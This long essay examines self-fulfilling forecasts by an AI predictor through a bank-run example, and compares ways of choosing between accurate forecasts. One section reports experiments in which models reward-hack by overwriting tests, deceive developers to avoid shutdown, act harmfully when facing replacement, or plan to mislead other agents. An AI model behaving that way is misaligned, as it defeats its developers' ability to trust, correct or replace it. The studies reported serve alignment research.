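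Oesterheld and colleagues think a predictor that takes outcomes as given would probably be safer, because it reports its beliefs instead of steering events towards a higher score. They acknowledge that the forecast it settles on depends on "contingent facts such as initialization". At the bank, this predictor has no incentive to cause a run, but it will cause runs nine times out of ten if its first guess is too high.

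### When the first guess stops mattering

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues, who introduced the theory of performative prediction in 2020, proved that retraining leads to the same stable model from any first guess if predictions influence the data weakly enough. For a single probability and the quadratic score, the influence is weak enough if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1 with some margin. The map for the sceptical public meets this condition, since its slope never exceeds 0.63. The original bank's map does not, because its slope reaches 1.245.

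Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when influence is strong. In one of his examples, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. Suppose that

watch time = α × quality + β × predicted watch time.

Quality is the stable signal, a cause of watch time that the model cannot affect. The platform retrains by least squares with a penalty δ on large predictions, so that

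next prediction = (α × quality + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ).

Each round multiplies the distance from the settled prediction by β/(1 + δ). If α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and there is no penalty, the distance shrinks by a tenth each round. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of the original distance is left, even though the platform's own predictions have nine times as much weight as quality.

If β is 1.5, the distance grows by half each round and the predictions never settle. With a penalty of 1, the distance shrinks by a quarter each round. Developers normally use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise in its data. Here the penalty limits the effect of the model's own influence.

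The penalty also makes the predictions inaccurate. With α at 0.1, β at 1.5 and a penalty of 1, the platform ends up predicting 2 minutes of watch time for a video of quality 10 and 1 minute for a video of quality 5, but people actually watch them for 4 minutes and 2 minutes. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the ranking of the videos but not the actual watch times. That is enough for a platform that only needs to decide what to show first, but not for a forecaster of bank runs, who needs accurate numbers.

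Hardt's formula is a straight line, so it can have only one self-consistent prediction unless β is exactly 1. It doesn't cover the choice between 0.1 and 0.9, but we can apply the same penalty to the bank-run forecast. Retraining then replaces p with f(p)/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.03, every first guess leads to a forecast of 0.095, at which the true chance of a run is 0.098. A very small penalty is therefore enough to lead the AI to the low forecast, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

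But this happens only because the developers recorded a run as 1 and a quiet year as 0, so the penalty lowers the announced chance of a run. With the opposite labels, the penalty would lower the announced chance of a quiet year, and a δ of 0.08 would lead every first guess to a forecast of about 0.92. An arbitrary choice of labels could therefore determine how many banks fail.

Hardt applies similar reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a tenth of the text in each round is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the first model's influence falls by a tenth per round. If developers instead keep all their old data and a tenth of each addition is fresh, the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve that influence. Without fresh text, it never fades. Fresh text has this effect only if earlier models did not influence it,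 and the newspaper's AI has no such text.

Sometimes retraining cannot settle. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, take from the 2020 paper an example much like Foster and Hart's, in which an event happens only if its forecast probability is 1/2 or less. If the model is retrained on the latest outcome each time, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Outcomes can jump sharply like this when officials act on a cut-off, for example by giving extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level.

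Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by having the forecaster keep every model produced during training and pick one at random each time. They prove that this mixture is stable on average, however people react, if the training method has "no regret", meaning that its average loss over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. For suitable losses, retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is one such method. In the example with the jump, its forecasts approach 1/2.

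This kind of stability is easy to achieve at the bank and does little to narrow the choice of forecast. An AI that tosses a coin in each town to decide whether to publish 0.1 or 0.9 is stable on average because its forecasts, like those based on the lamp on the town hall, beat any single forecast used everywhere. An AI that publishes 0 or 1 at random is also stable on average, with a mean squared error of about 0.07, even though every forecast it makes is wrong. The guarantee rules out endless cycles of retraining but does not ensure that any individual forecast is accurate.

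### Training text as the source of the first guess

Before it learns to forecast, a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text about how banks, depositors and AI systems behave. This text is a natural source for its first guess, so the number it starts from is not arbitrary.

Researchers have mostly tested how such text affects the model's own conduct, which is an extreme case of a self-fulfilling forecast. A language model that writes an AI assistant's replies is in effect predicting what such an assistant would do, and the assistant does whatever the model predicts. Almost any expectation about the assistant could then come true, so the model's initial expectation should matter a great deal.

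Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested this at Anthropic with invented documents about the company's model, Claude. Reward hacking means earning a high score while defeating the task's purpose. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said Claude never did it. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. The largest model's rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% if trained on the first set and 3.5% if trained on the second. Further training of the kind companies give a model before release removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, such as overwriting the tests that check the model's code. Some milder effects survived in weaker form.

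In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Documents they added made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being shut down.

| Training text | Harmful choices on topics in the added documents | Harmful choices on other topics |
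|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of good behaviour had a large effect that extended to new topics, while extra descriptions of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not. After further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on descriptions of well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, so in this experiment the extra predictions of bad behaviour were not self-fulfilling once training was complete.

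Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well in practice. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), midtraining the model means training it after its initial training on general text and before its later training on specific tasks. Researchers gave 230,000 of the same documents to a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, then trained it to reason. Documents about good and bad AI had clearly different effects on answers to multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues. In conversations, models given either set behaved as well as or better than a model given neither. When the models worked as agents, their average results did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, however the AI in them behaved.

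Earlier text has a clearer effect when later data fit more than one interpretation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Li and colleagues used the same method to reduce harmful actions by models acting as company email agents that learn they may be replaced. Training on documents explaining why an AI should not protect itself at others' expense, and then on example conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model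 and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small amount of later data can override this effect. They trained models on documents about dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or maximised profit, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples of choosing ships for a trading company, in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

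These results fit the theory of retraining. A model's first guess determines which answer it settles on when the later data fit several answers equally well, but the model moves away from that guess when the data contradict it. If training text full of bank panics led the newspaper's AI to start with a forecast near 0.9, its later data would confirm that forecast. But no model in these experiments had to forecast an outside event that its own forecast could cause.

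Beliefs about other people can also spoil an outcome that depends on cooperation. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a model on documents that described the same tasks but gave AI users different motives. In some copies' documents, most users wanted to help others, and in other copies' documents, most wanted to exploit others. The researchers then formed groups of one trained copy and four ordinary models that shared a limited resource. All 15 groups with a copy trained on exploitative users used up the resource before the end of the simulated year, while 14 of the 15 groups with a copy trained on helpful users preserved it.

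Pessimism about others cannot fully explain the collapse, because in every run the copy that had read about exploitative users privately planned in the first month to mislead the rest of its group. In another test, each copy could send up to $10 to an AI user with a record of repaying generously. The copies that had read about exploitative users sent $3.70 on average, and the others sent about $8.60. Yet when Kumar and colleagues asked how much the user would return if sent the full $10, both kinds of copy predicted about $15.

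## Which criteria still apply when one predictor makes the forecast

Economists and game theorists devised their selection criteria for crowds in which each person has to guess what the others will do, but the newspaper's AI is the only forecaster. Hardly anyone has applied the criteria to a lone predictor, so unless a source is named, the counterparts suggested here and all the calculations for the bank are inferences from the theory, not published results.

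### Whose payoffs count

Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for every player. A predictor trained for accuracy has no payoff except its score, and under the usual scoring rules, self-fulfilling forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected score. Choosing between them would therefore require someone else's payoffs.

In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026) choose between two equilibrium forecasts by comparing the losses of the people involved. In their model, a central bank's staff forecast inflation. Policymakers infer from the forecast what inflation would be if they did nothing, then act to offset part of the gap between that figure and their target. The staff don't know how strongly policymakers will act. In equilibrium, the staff do best by using the forecasting formula that policymakers expect, and two linear formulas meet this condition.

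Suppose the target is 2%, inflation would be 5% without action, and policymakers are equally likely to offset 10% or 90% of the gap. Inflation will then be either 4.7% or 2.3%, for an average of 3.5%.

| | First equilibrium | Second equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Staff forecast | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Average inflation minus forecast | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Average squared error | 1.8 | 7.2 |

Both forecasts are too low on average. But if the staff published 3.5% in the first equilibrium, policymakers would infer that inflation was heading for 7% and react too strongly.

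Policymakers who know the formula can infer the 5% from either forecast, so they do equally well in both equilibria. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu choose the first because in it the staff's losses are smaller and the forecast is less biased. They also point out that as the staff's uncertainty about policy disappears, the first forecast approaches average inflation. The second remains an equilibrium only because policymakers react in a way that makes every forecast equally good for the staff.

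In the bank example, neither the forecaster's loss nor bias distinguishes 0.1 from 0.9. The depositors' payoffs favour 0.1, but choosing on that basis requires deciding that the depositors' interests are the ones that count. If a rival bank would gain from the run, neither outcome is better for everyone.

One reason to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, is to avoid having to give an AI the right goals. Rubi and Johannes also object, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, that asking an oracle to choose the forecast that is better for humanity brings that problem back. Bengio and colleagues keep such goals out of the predictor and allow separate code to weigh predicted consequences, using explicit criteria that people can audit. Payoff dominance could be one of those criteria, but it gives no reason to expect an accuracy-seeking predictor to choose 0.1 by itself.

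### Random errors in place of doubt

Risk dominance selects the action that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. A lone predictor has no other players to be unsure about, but Young, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob, also derived risk dominance from players' rare mistakes. For a predictor, the nearest counterpart to those mistakes is random error as it repeatedly revises its forecast. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes each round of retraining as the step that unlimited data would produce, plus an error from using a finite sample.

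To see which forecast such errors favour, picture the forecast as a ball on a hilly track whose downhill slope at p is f(p) − p. The height of the track is

V(p) = 1.5(p⁴/4 − 1.6p³/3 + 0.345p² − 0.054p).

The valleys are at 0.1 (height −0.0037) and 0.9 (height 0.0091), with a hilltop between them at 0.6 (height 0.0135). The ball therefore has to climb about 0.0172 to leave the low forecast but only 0.0044 to leave the high one.

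Without errors, the ball rolls into a valley and stays there. With errors, it eventually crosses the hill. If each update moves the forecast a small fraction g of the way towards the latest measured frequency of runs, the average wait is roughly proportional to

exp(2 × climb / (g × variance of the measurement error)).

The table shows the waits when g is 0.1. Samples of 11 and 25 towns typically give errors of these sizes when the probability of a run is 50%.

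| Standard deviation of the error | Average updates before leaving 0.9 | Average updates before leaving 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 12,000 | nearly 800 million |
| 0.10 | about 1.5 million | about 150 quadrillion |

In the long run, the AI would spend almost all its time near 0.1. The calculation assumes errors are equally large everywhere. Errors from counting runs are larger near 0.6 than near 0.1 or 0.9, but allowing for this only reduces the ratio between the two climbs from 3.9 to about 3.6.

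Errors, like risk dominance, don't necessarily favour the better forecast. If the threshold were at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the track would be mirrored and errors would favour 0.9.

The errors also have to persist. Hardt shows for a linear model that training with a constant step size leaves some random error permanently, while steps that shrink at a suitable rate remove it. An AI trained with shrinking steps may therefore never cross the hill. Even with constant steps, an AI that updated once a day with errors of 0.10 would take about 4,000 years on average to leave 0.9. Errors favour the low forecast, but in practice the first guess will often matter more.

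### Reasoning and retraining

Eductive stability depends on what people can deduce about one another's expectations. A lone predictor that knows the reaction map can solve f(p) = p directly. The people who forecast alone in Bao and Duffy's experiment could do the same.

Guesnerie's test still shows what readers could deduce without a forecast. If they could work out that the chance of a run is 0.1, they would have good reason to dismiss a forecast of 0.9. At the original bank, they can only narrow the chance to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the newspaper can make a run likely or unlikely. The test therefore measures how much power the predictor has over the outcome, but it doesn't show how the predictor will use that power.

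A predictor could still face a version of the crowd's problem if it treats its own published forecast as another fact about the world. Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that models a copy of itself, which models another copy, and so on. It may settle on a self-consistent forecast, but nobody knows which one. They suggest ending the chain by having the oracle assume that a simpler forecaster has taken its place. If the simpler forecaster always output 0.5, the newspaper's AI would forecast 0.476. This gives a single but inaccurate answer, because publishing 0.476 would make the true chance 0.446.

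Learning stability carries over most directly, as retraining. It rules out 0.6 and leaves the first guess to decide between 0.1 and 0.9.

However, a predictor that learns about the reaction map could avoid this restriction. In Hardt's linear model, each change in the prediction is a fixed multiple of the one before. Developers can work out that multiple from two rounds of retraining and then calculate the self-consistent prediction directly, even if retraining would never reach it. Suppose the newspaper's developers start at 0.61. Retraining gives 0.6122 and then 0.6149, so the second change is about 1.22 times the first. Hardt's formula then gives 0.5998, the one self-consistent forecast that ordinary retraining moves away from. A method meant to save time could therefore lead the AI to that forecast.

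Oesterheld and colleagues warn that if developers try many training methods and keep the one with the highest total score, they may select a method that exploits the forecast's influence, even if they removed the incentive to do so from each training step. The resulting forecast need not be self-consistent.

### Simple predictors

The closest counterpart of McCallum's MSV criterion in machine learning is a preference for simple predictors, but the two can disagree.

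Suppose an earlier AI based its forecasts on the colour of the town hall lamp, so the colour now predicts runs. Ignoring the lamp would add 0.16 to a new model's average squared error. Training would drop the lamp only if the reward for a simpler model exceeded 0.16, whereas McCallum's criterion would drop it however well it predicted runs.

A preference for simplicity can also remove variables that matter. If a bank's assets had a small but real effect on the chance of a run, a simple predictor might leave them out, while the MSV solution would include them. Other methods of simplifying, such as the penalty in Hardt's model, remove no variables. Like the MSV criterion, a count of variables cannot distinguish a forecast of 0.1 from a forecast of 0.9.

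### What readers expect and what they know privately

A crowd looks for an outcome that already stands out, but a trusted predictor can make one stand out by announcing it. The focal-point criterion still applies only through readers' existing expectations, which are part of the reaction map. If 9% of depositors always expected a 0.9 chance of a run, and the AI overlooked them and published 0.1, the true chance would be about 0.17. The predictor therefore has to estimate which outcome readers already find obvious, whether or not that outcome stands out in its own data.

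Global games are the least useful here, because they yield a single outcome only when readers' private estimates differ, and a precise public forecast can make several outcomes possible again. The predictor's own uncertainty does not replace those differences.

The argument might apply to an AI assistant that answers each depositor privately. If its answers contained small independent errors, and depositors had no precise public information, they could again be unsure whether others had received better or worse news, which could restore the single threshold. But if the assistant gave everyone the same answer and they all knew it, that answer would be as public as a forecast printed in a newspaper.

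### Several predictors and many copies

In the earlier case, two rival newspapers each have half the readers, and their forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 lead to a true chance of 0.5. If both newspapers retrain their AIs on this result, both will forecast 0.5, and further retraining will take both to 0.1. But if the pessimistic newspaper starts with more than 62.5% of the readers, the first true chance is above 0.6 and both end up at 0.9.

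Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that when AI systems and people adapt to one another, details such as the timing, scale and interface of a system's release may determine which equilibrium results, and that a bad one may be hard or impossible to escape. Their position paper does not test how often this happens.

In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) measure, for every pair of predictors, how far a change in one can move the other's next retrained version. They put these numbers in a matrix and calculate its spectral radius, the factor by which the network multiplies a disturbance each round in the long run. If the radius is below 1 and some technical conditions hold, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and retraining reaches it from any starting point.

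For example, suppose nine predictors form a ring, and a change in one's forecast changes only the next one's, by half as much. The radius is 0.5, so the forecasts settle. An older test, which combines all the influences into one number without regard to who affects whom, gives 1.5 and so doesn't guarantee that they settle. Several weak influences can also combine to push the radius above 1. If a change in any of four predictors' forecasts moves its own next forecast and each of the others' by 0.3 times as much, the radius is 1.2.

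With one predictor, the condition reduces to the earlier rule that the predictor's influence must be weak, and the original bank fails that rule. Dividing the readers between two newspapers reduces each newspaper's influence but does not help, because the radius is still 1.245, the steepest slope of f.

When the radius is above 1, the guarantee no longer holds, but the system may still be stable. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy examples in which every method of learning from local information keeps losing accuracy for a long time, but they don't claim that all systems above the threshold behave this way. They also acknowledge that the influences are hard to measure, because measuring them requires knowing what would have happened if another predictor had made a different forecast. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee for random mixtures of past models to several predictors.

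The crowd criteria apply again when each predictor has little influence and has to anticipate the others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when every trader in a prediction market has a small weight, the equilibrium forecast is close to a self-consistent one. No trader can choose which one, so each has to anticipate the others, as depositors do.

Hiding each predictor's influence from itself may not prevent this. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle that answers as if nobody will see its own forecast but everybody will see the other's. They argue that the oracles would keep responding to each other until they reached a self-consistent forecast. This is true for the bank, where each forecast is correct given the other only if both are 0.1, both are 0.6 or both are 0.9. The argument fails for the commuters in the earlier road example. One oracle could forecast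 that jams are certain and the other that there will be none, and each forecast would be correct if commuters saw only the other.

Many copies of one model can act as a single predictor or as many separate ones. If every depositor consults a copy and all the copies give the same answer, together they have as much influence as the newspaper's AI, so a copy would misjudge the outcome if it treated its own answer as too small to matter. If the copies can answer differently and each advises one depositor, uncertainty about the other copies' answers matters again, and so do the depositors' payoffs. The copies of R1 in Anand and colleagues' fund experiment were in this position.

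### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | What it assumes about a crowd | Counterpart for a lone predictor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Everyone has a stake in the outcome | Readers' payoffs, if somebody decides to use them | Can serve as a rule, but does not predict the AI's choice |
| Risk dominance | Players doubt one another or make mistakes | Persistent random errors in revision | Favours 0.1 at this bank, often too slowly to matter |
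| Eductive stability | People share knowledge of the situation and of one another's rationality | Whether readers could deduce the outcome unaided | Measures the predictor's power, not its choice |
| Learning stability | People gradually correct their errors | Retraining | Applies most directly; excludes 0.6 but leaves 0.1 and 0.9 |
| MSV criterion | People ignore variables they do not need | A preference for simple predictors | Agrees only sometimes; cannot separate 0.1 from 0.9 |
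| Focal points | One outcome stands out to everybody | An estimate of what readers already expect | Can change which forecasts are accurate |
| Global games | Each person has a private estimate | None for a public forecast | Weakest; may return if readers get different private answers |

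## Rules written in advance for choosing the forecast

The makers of the newspaper's AI could decide beforehand how to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, or find a way to avoid choosing, rather than leave the choice to training.

### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

The newspaper could ask its AI how likely a run would be if nobody read the forecast. The right answer, which Grunberg and Modigliani called the correct private forecast, is called the baseline.

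*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how people could ask a language model about imaginary worlds. They give it some text as evidence, and it predicts what else someone would observe in a world that contained that text. The newspaper could supply a notice that it printed nothing that day, but the model would also infer why. In one of the examples, a model with detailed information about a researcher is given evidence that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, and it infers an earthquake. Given the newspaper's notice, a model might likewise infer a storm, or a run that had already begun.

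Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training their predictor to treat the release of a forecast as an intervention, something imposed from outside. Releasing a forecast then changes the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

Heitzig's more basic objection is that anyone who asks the question intends to read the answer, so the question's premise is false and the answer "describes the wrong world". The resulting error is modest at the bank, where publishing a baseline of 0.4 lowers the true chance to 0.355, and no baseline would make the forecast wrong by more than about eight percentage points. The error can be much larger on the commuters' road. If the chance of a jam would be 10% without a forecast, publishing that figure sends most drivers to the main road and raises the chance to 85%. Counterfactual answers are therefore safest when too few people read them to affect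 the outcome, as when a regulator keeps the number private.

### Separate code that picks the safer forecast

Bengio and colleagues' predictor can also estimate what would happen if the newspaper released any particular forecast. Separate code then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here y is the event, x is the background information, Q is the predictor's estimate and Q̃ is the forecast the code releases. The "do" marks the release as an intervention. For the bank, this is the equation f(p) = p, with the predictor's estimate of the reaction map in place of the true one.

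If no forecast satisfies the equation, the code can release one that comes close. In Foster and Hart's example of a reaction map that jumps at 50%, the closest forecast is 50%, but the event then never happens, so even this forecast is wrong by 50 points.

If several forecasts satisfy the equation, the code must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues accept criteria such as calibration on past data, how closely a forecast satisfies the equation, and the predictor's estimate of harm. If the designers define harm as a bank run, the code can use that criterion to choose and release the forecast of 0.1.

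A guardrail also compares each release with silence. With a baseline of 0.4, publishing 0.9 would multiply the odds of a run by 13.5, from 2:3 to 9:1, so the guardrail would block it unless its limit was very loose. It would allow 0.1, which lowers the odds. In a calmer town with a baseline of 0.05, even 0.1 would roughly double the odds, and a strict guardrail would block that too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this check relies on silence being the cautious option, and that many releases could each pass it and still have a large combined effect.

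The code must use harm only to choose among accurate forecasts. If it accepted any forecast within ten points of the truth, it would publish a number close to 0, which would make the true chance about 0.081. That would result in about two fewer runs per hundred towns than publishing 0.1, but the forecast would be false, and readers who noticed would start to discount it.

Somebody also has to define harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question and leave to people. They add that the definition need not be perfect, because the guardrail uses it but the predictor's training does not reward or punish the consequences of forecasts. This is a fair reply to the worry that a predictor would learn to exploit a bad definition, but it is less reassuring when the definition determines which of two accurate forecasts comes true. Designers who count only runs as harm would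 choose the forecast of 0.1 even for a badly managed bank whose customers would lose less if it closed early. Manso's advice to give the milder of two accurate ratings has a similar weakness for firms close to failure.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult a forecaster to act on the answer, but he objects to letting the forecaster choose which forecast comes true. If several forecasts would each come true if published, a capable system could learn to pick among them for their effects, such as making the world easier to predict. He proposes that the AI publish a set of probabilities, using a rule that leaves it nothing to choose.

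Requiring only that the true chance fall somewhere in the set once people have read it is too weak. A set containing only 0.1 passes, and so does a set containing only 0.9, so the AI would still have to choose between them. The whole range from 0 to 1 always passes but gives readers no information.

Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down. A depositor who reads that the chance is between 0.1 and 0.4 may decide to act as if it were 0.2, and the forecast gives them no reason not to. Let C be the published set, C′ any part of it, and f(C′) the true chance if people act on that part. The set is strongly self-consistent if

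C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

C then contains exactly the chances that some reading of it would bring about. The empty set counts as a part of C and represents a refusal to answer, so C always contains the baseline.

Many sets can meet this condition, but Heitzig would have the AI publish the smallest, which lies inside all the others. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging a set can only add to the outcomes it might produce. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that an operation with this property has a smallest solution, called the least fixed point. If nobody reacts to forecasts, this set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast.

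For a simple probability, he suggests allowing only intervals. With a baseline of 0.4, the AI starts with a set containing 0.4 and adds to the set the chance that would result from announcing 0.4, which is 0.355. Repeating this step with each new number adds 0.304, then 0.250, and so on towards 0.1. Filling the gaps gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. With a baseline of 0.65, the numbers rise through 0.660 and 0.672 towards 0.9, giving the interval from 0.65 to 0.9.

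Heitzig proves that if the reaction map is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, the interval always runs from the baseline to the equilibrium that repeated revision reaches from there. The bank's map dips very slightly near 0, but this does not affect either interval. He also assumes that people who read a range do not overreact to it, meaning that the true chance stays within the range of outcomes that the individual numbers would have produced.

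The rule treats runs and quiet years alike, so it would give an equivalent answer if the developers swapped the labels 0 and 1. The penalty on large predictions could push a retrained model towards either outcome, depending on which one is labelled 0.

Heitzig also describes an even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. In the bank example, if the answer must be an interval, this set runs from 0.1 to 0.9 for both baselines.

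### The rules compared at the bank

The table shows the results of applying each rule to a hundred towns with banks like this one. The ranges assume that depositors do not overreact to an interval.

| Rule | Forecast if the baseline is 0.4 | Runs in 100 towns | Forecast if the baseline is 0.65 | Runs in 100 towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | None | 40 | None | 65 |
| Answer as if nobody will read it | 0.4 | 36 | 0.65 | 66 |
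| Pick the accurate forecast with the fewest runs | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Heitzig's smallest interval | 0.1 to 0.4 | 10 to 36 | 0.65 to 0.9 | 66 to 90 |
| Heitzig's even-handed interval | 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 90 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 90 |

In the more nervous towns, the smallest interval leaves out 0.1, although 0.1 would be accurate if the newspaper published it. Heitzig thinks this is right, because someone who starts from the baseline and keeps revising will never reach 0.1. But the newspaper could publish 0.1 straight away, without revising step by step. Under Heitzig's rule, it instead publishes a forecast that causes at least as many runs as publishing nothing would.

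The interval also changes abruptly when the baseline crosses the threshold between the basins. A baseline of 0.59 gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.59, and a baseline of 0.61 gives one from 0.61 to 0.9. Heitzig rejects an alternative interval that runs from the baseline to the nearest stable equilibrium. With a baseline of 0.55, that interval would run from 0.55 to 0.9, but readers who acted on 0.55 would lower the true chance to 0.538, outside the interval.

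Because of this sensitivity, an AI with a preferred outcome could still influence the answer by slightly misreporting the baseline. Heitzig's safeguard is to train the part that estimates people's reactions only for accuracy and have a separate search calculate the interval. However, only the forecast that the newspaper publishes can be checked against a real outcome, and he lists how to estimate reactions to the others as an open question. In a town that reads the newspaper every day, nobody observes the baseline. Bengio and colleagues' rule has a similar difficulty, since their code has to compare unreleased forecasts.

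The even-handed interval does not depend on which side of 0.6 the baseline falls, but it is too wide to help anyone decide whether to withdraw. Depositors who knew the reaction map could work out the same range without a forecast. The problem also appears in Heitzig's startup example, where he supposes that ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success towards the baseline of 0.4. If the oracle tells her that the chance is between 0.1 and 0.9, it becomes about 0.41, almost the same as if she had received no answer.

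Her reaction also violates the assumption about overreacting to a range. If the answer doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest set then contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and a few scattered points up to 0.40. Depositors may dislike ambiguity too, so the neat intervals for the bank could be optimistic.

Sets may be more useful inside a guardrail. Heitzig suggests that the guardrail could compare the upper end of a range of harm estimates with its limit, then release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision.

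### Whether a forecaster may choose the better outcome

Publishing 0.1 because it leads to fewer runs means deciding for depositors, even if the forecast is true. Philosophers of science have debated such decisions mainly in work about pandemic models. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, reports Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard's view that influencing events in this way "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". They argue that scientists should supply estimates and let the public and policymakers weigh costs against benefits.

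Ortmann finds four complaints in this debate: that a forecaster who steers people hides what it is doing, takes over a job that belongs to politicians or central bankers, misrepresents the situation, and may impose an outcome that some people don't want. The complaint about misrepresentation is weaker when both forecasts are accurate, but it still applies, because a forecast of 0.1 gives depositors the right odds while letting them think the odds were a fixed fact about the bank.

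Donal Khosrowi proposes that modellers should make the same choices whatever outcome they personally favour. For the newspaper, this principle would favour Heitzig's rule, which ignores whether runs are good or bad, over breaking ties by harm. Ortmann replies that ignoring foreseeable effects is itself a value judgement. This is a serious objection in the nervous towns, where a rule that is neutral about runs could lead to 90 runs instead of 10.

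Another suggestion is to publish only conditional forecasts, which describe what would follow from people's actions and leave the decision to them. This works for a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy habit, since the patient alone decides whether to change it. In Ortmann's example of a bank run, an economist announces that a bank will fail if 10% of customers withdraw their money. No single customer controls whether that happens, and the announcement may make customers so nervous that withdrawals by 5% are enough to start a run, which would make the forecast false.

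Ortmann's argument concerns forecasts that already affect events. The forecaster can keep publishing the forecast, stop publishing it or replace it. Each option affects people who have not agreed to it, so Ortmann concludes that some paternalistic choice is unavoidable and that at least one such choice must be justifiable. His main example is the claim that every country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. If this claim discourages countries from cooperating on climate change, experts who keep repeating it help to make it true.

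The argument is a good answer to the view that steering is never legitimate, but it is little help in deciding which way to steer. It also does not apply to a newspaper that has not yet published a forecast, because there is no existing influence that staying silent would prolong.

Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that the main danger is a forecast whose influence exceeds its quality. He measures a forecast's power by how far its publication moves events from the baseline. His example of excessive power is a 2010 finding by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that public debt above 90% of national income is associated with negative growth. Governments used it to justify spending cuts before other economists found a spreadsheet error and flaws in the method.

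This test would not count against either 0.1 or 0.9, since both are accurate. But van Basshuysen also thinks forecasters should anticipate very harmful effects and avoid them, which favours 0.1. Where people disagree about what is harmful, he considers two sources of authority. Forecasters could follow shared values and democratically endorsed aims, or the public could treat forecasters as representatives who may make some decisions on its behalf.

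He also wants influence spread among more voices. That is sensible protection against errors like Reinhart and Rogoff's, but it could backfire at the bank, where two equally popular rival newspapers can both end up wrong.

Ortmann doesn't consider it paternalistic for forecasters to steer openly under a clear mandate, as economists do when a government asks them to design an auction. The newspaper could similarly state beside its forecast that if several forecasts would come true, it publishes the one with the fewest bank runs. Depositors who trusted the AI's calculations would still have reason to believe a forecast of 0.1, because the rule allows that forecast only if it would be accurate. A rival bank that stood to gain from a run might object, and a regulator could hear the objection before approving the rule.
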